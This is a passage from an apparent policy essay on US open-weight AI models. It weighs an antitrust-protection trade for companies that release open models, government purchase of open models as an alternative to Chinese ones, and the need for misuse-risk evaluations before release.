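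Companies could decline the trade if antitrust protection is worth less to them than a few more months of sales. Congress could improve the offer by buying open models for government use, which would also give agencies an alternative if it bans Chinese ones. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) doubts that there is much to fix. It argues that if customers abandon expensive models for free ones, the best models are not worth the extra price. That is a fair answer to a company worried about its profits, but not to a government worried about relying on a rival for the next version.

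Supplying American models also fails to reduce the danger of misuse, and may slightly increase it, because a better free model helps criminals as well as start-ups. The risk evaluations in the Manhattan Institute's proposal are therefore essential. A company whose model fails them would have to publish a weaker model or miss its release date.
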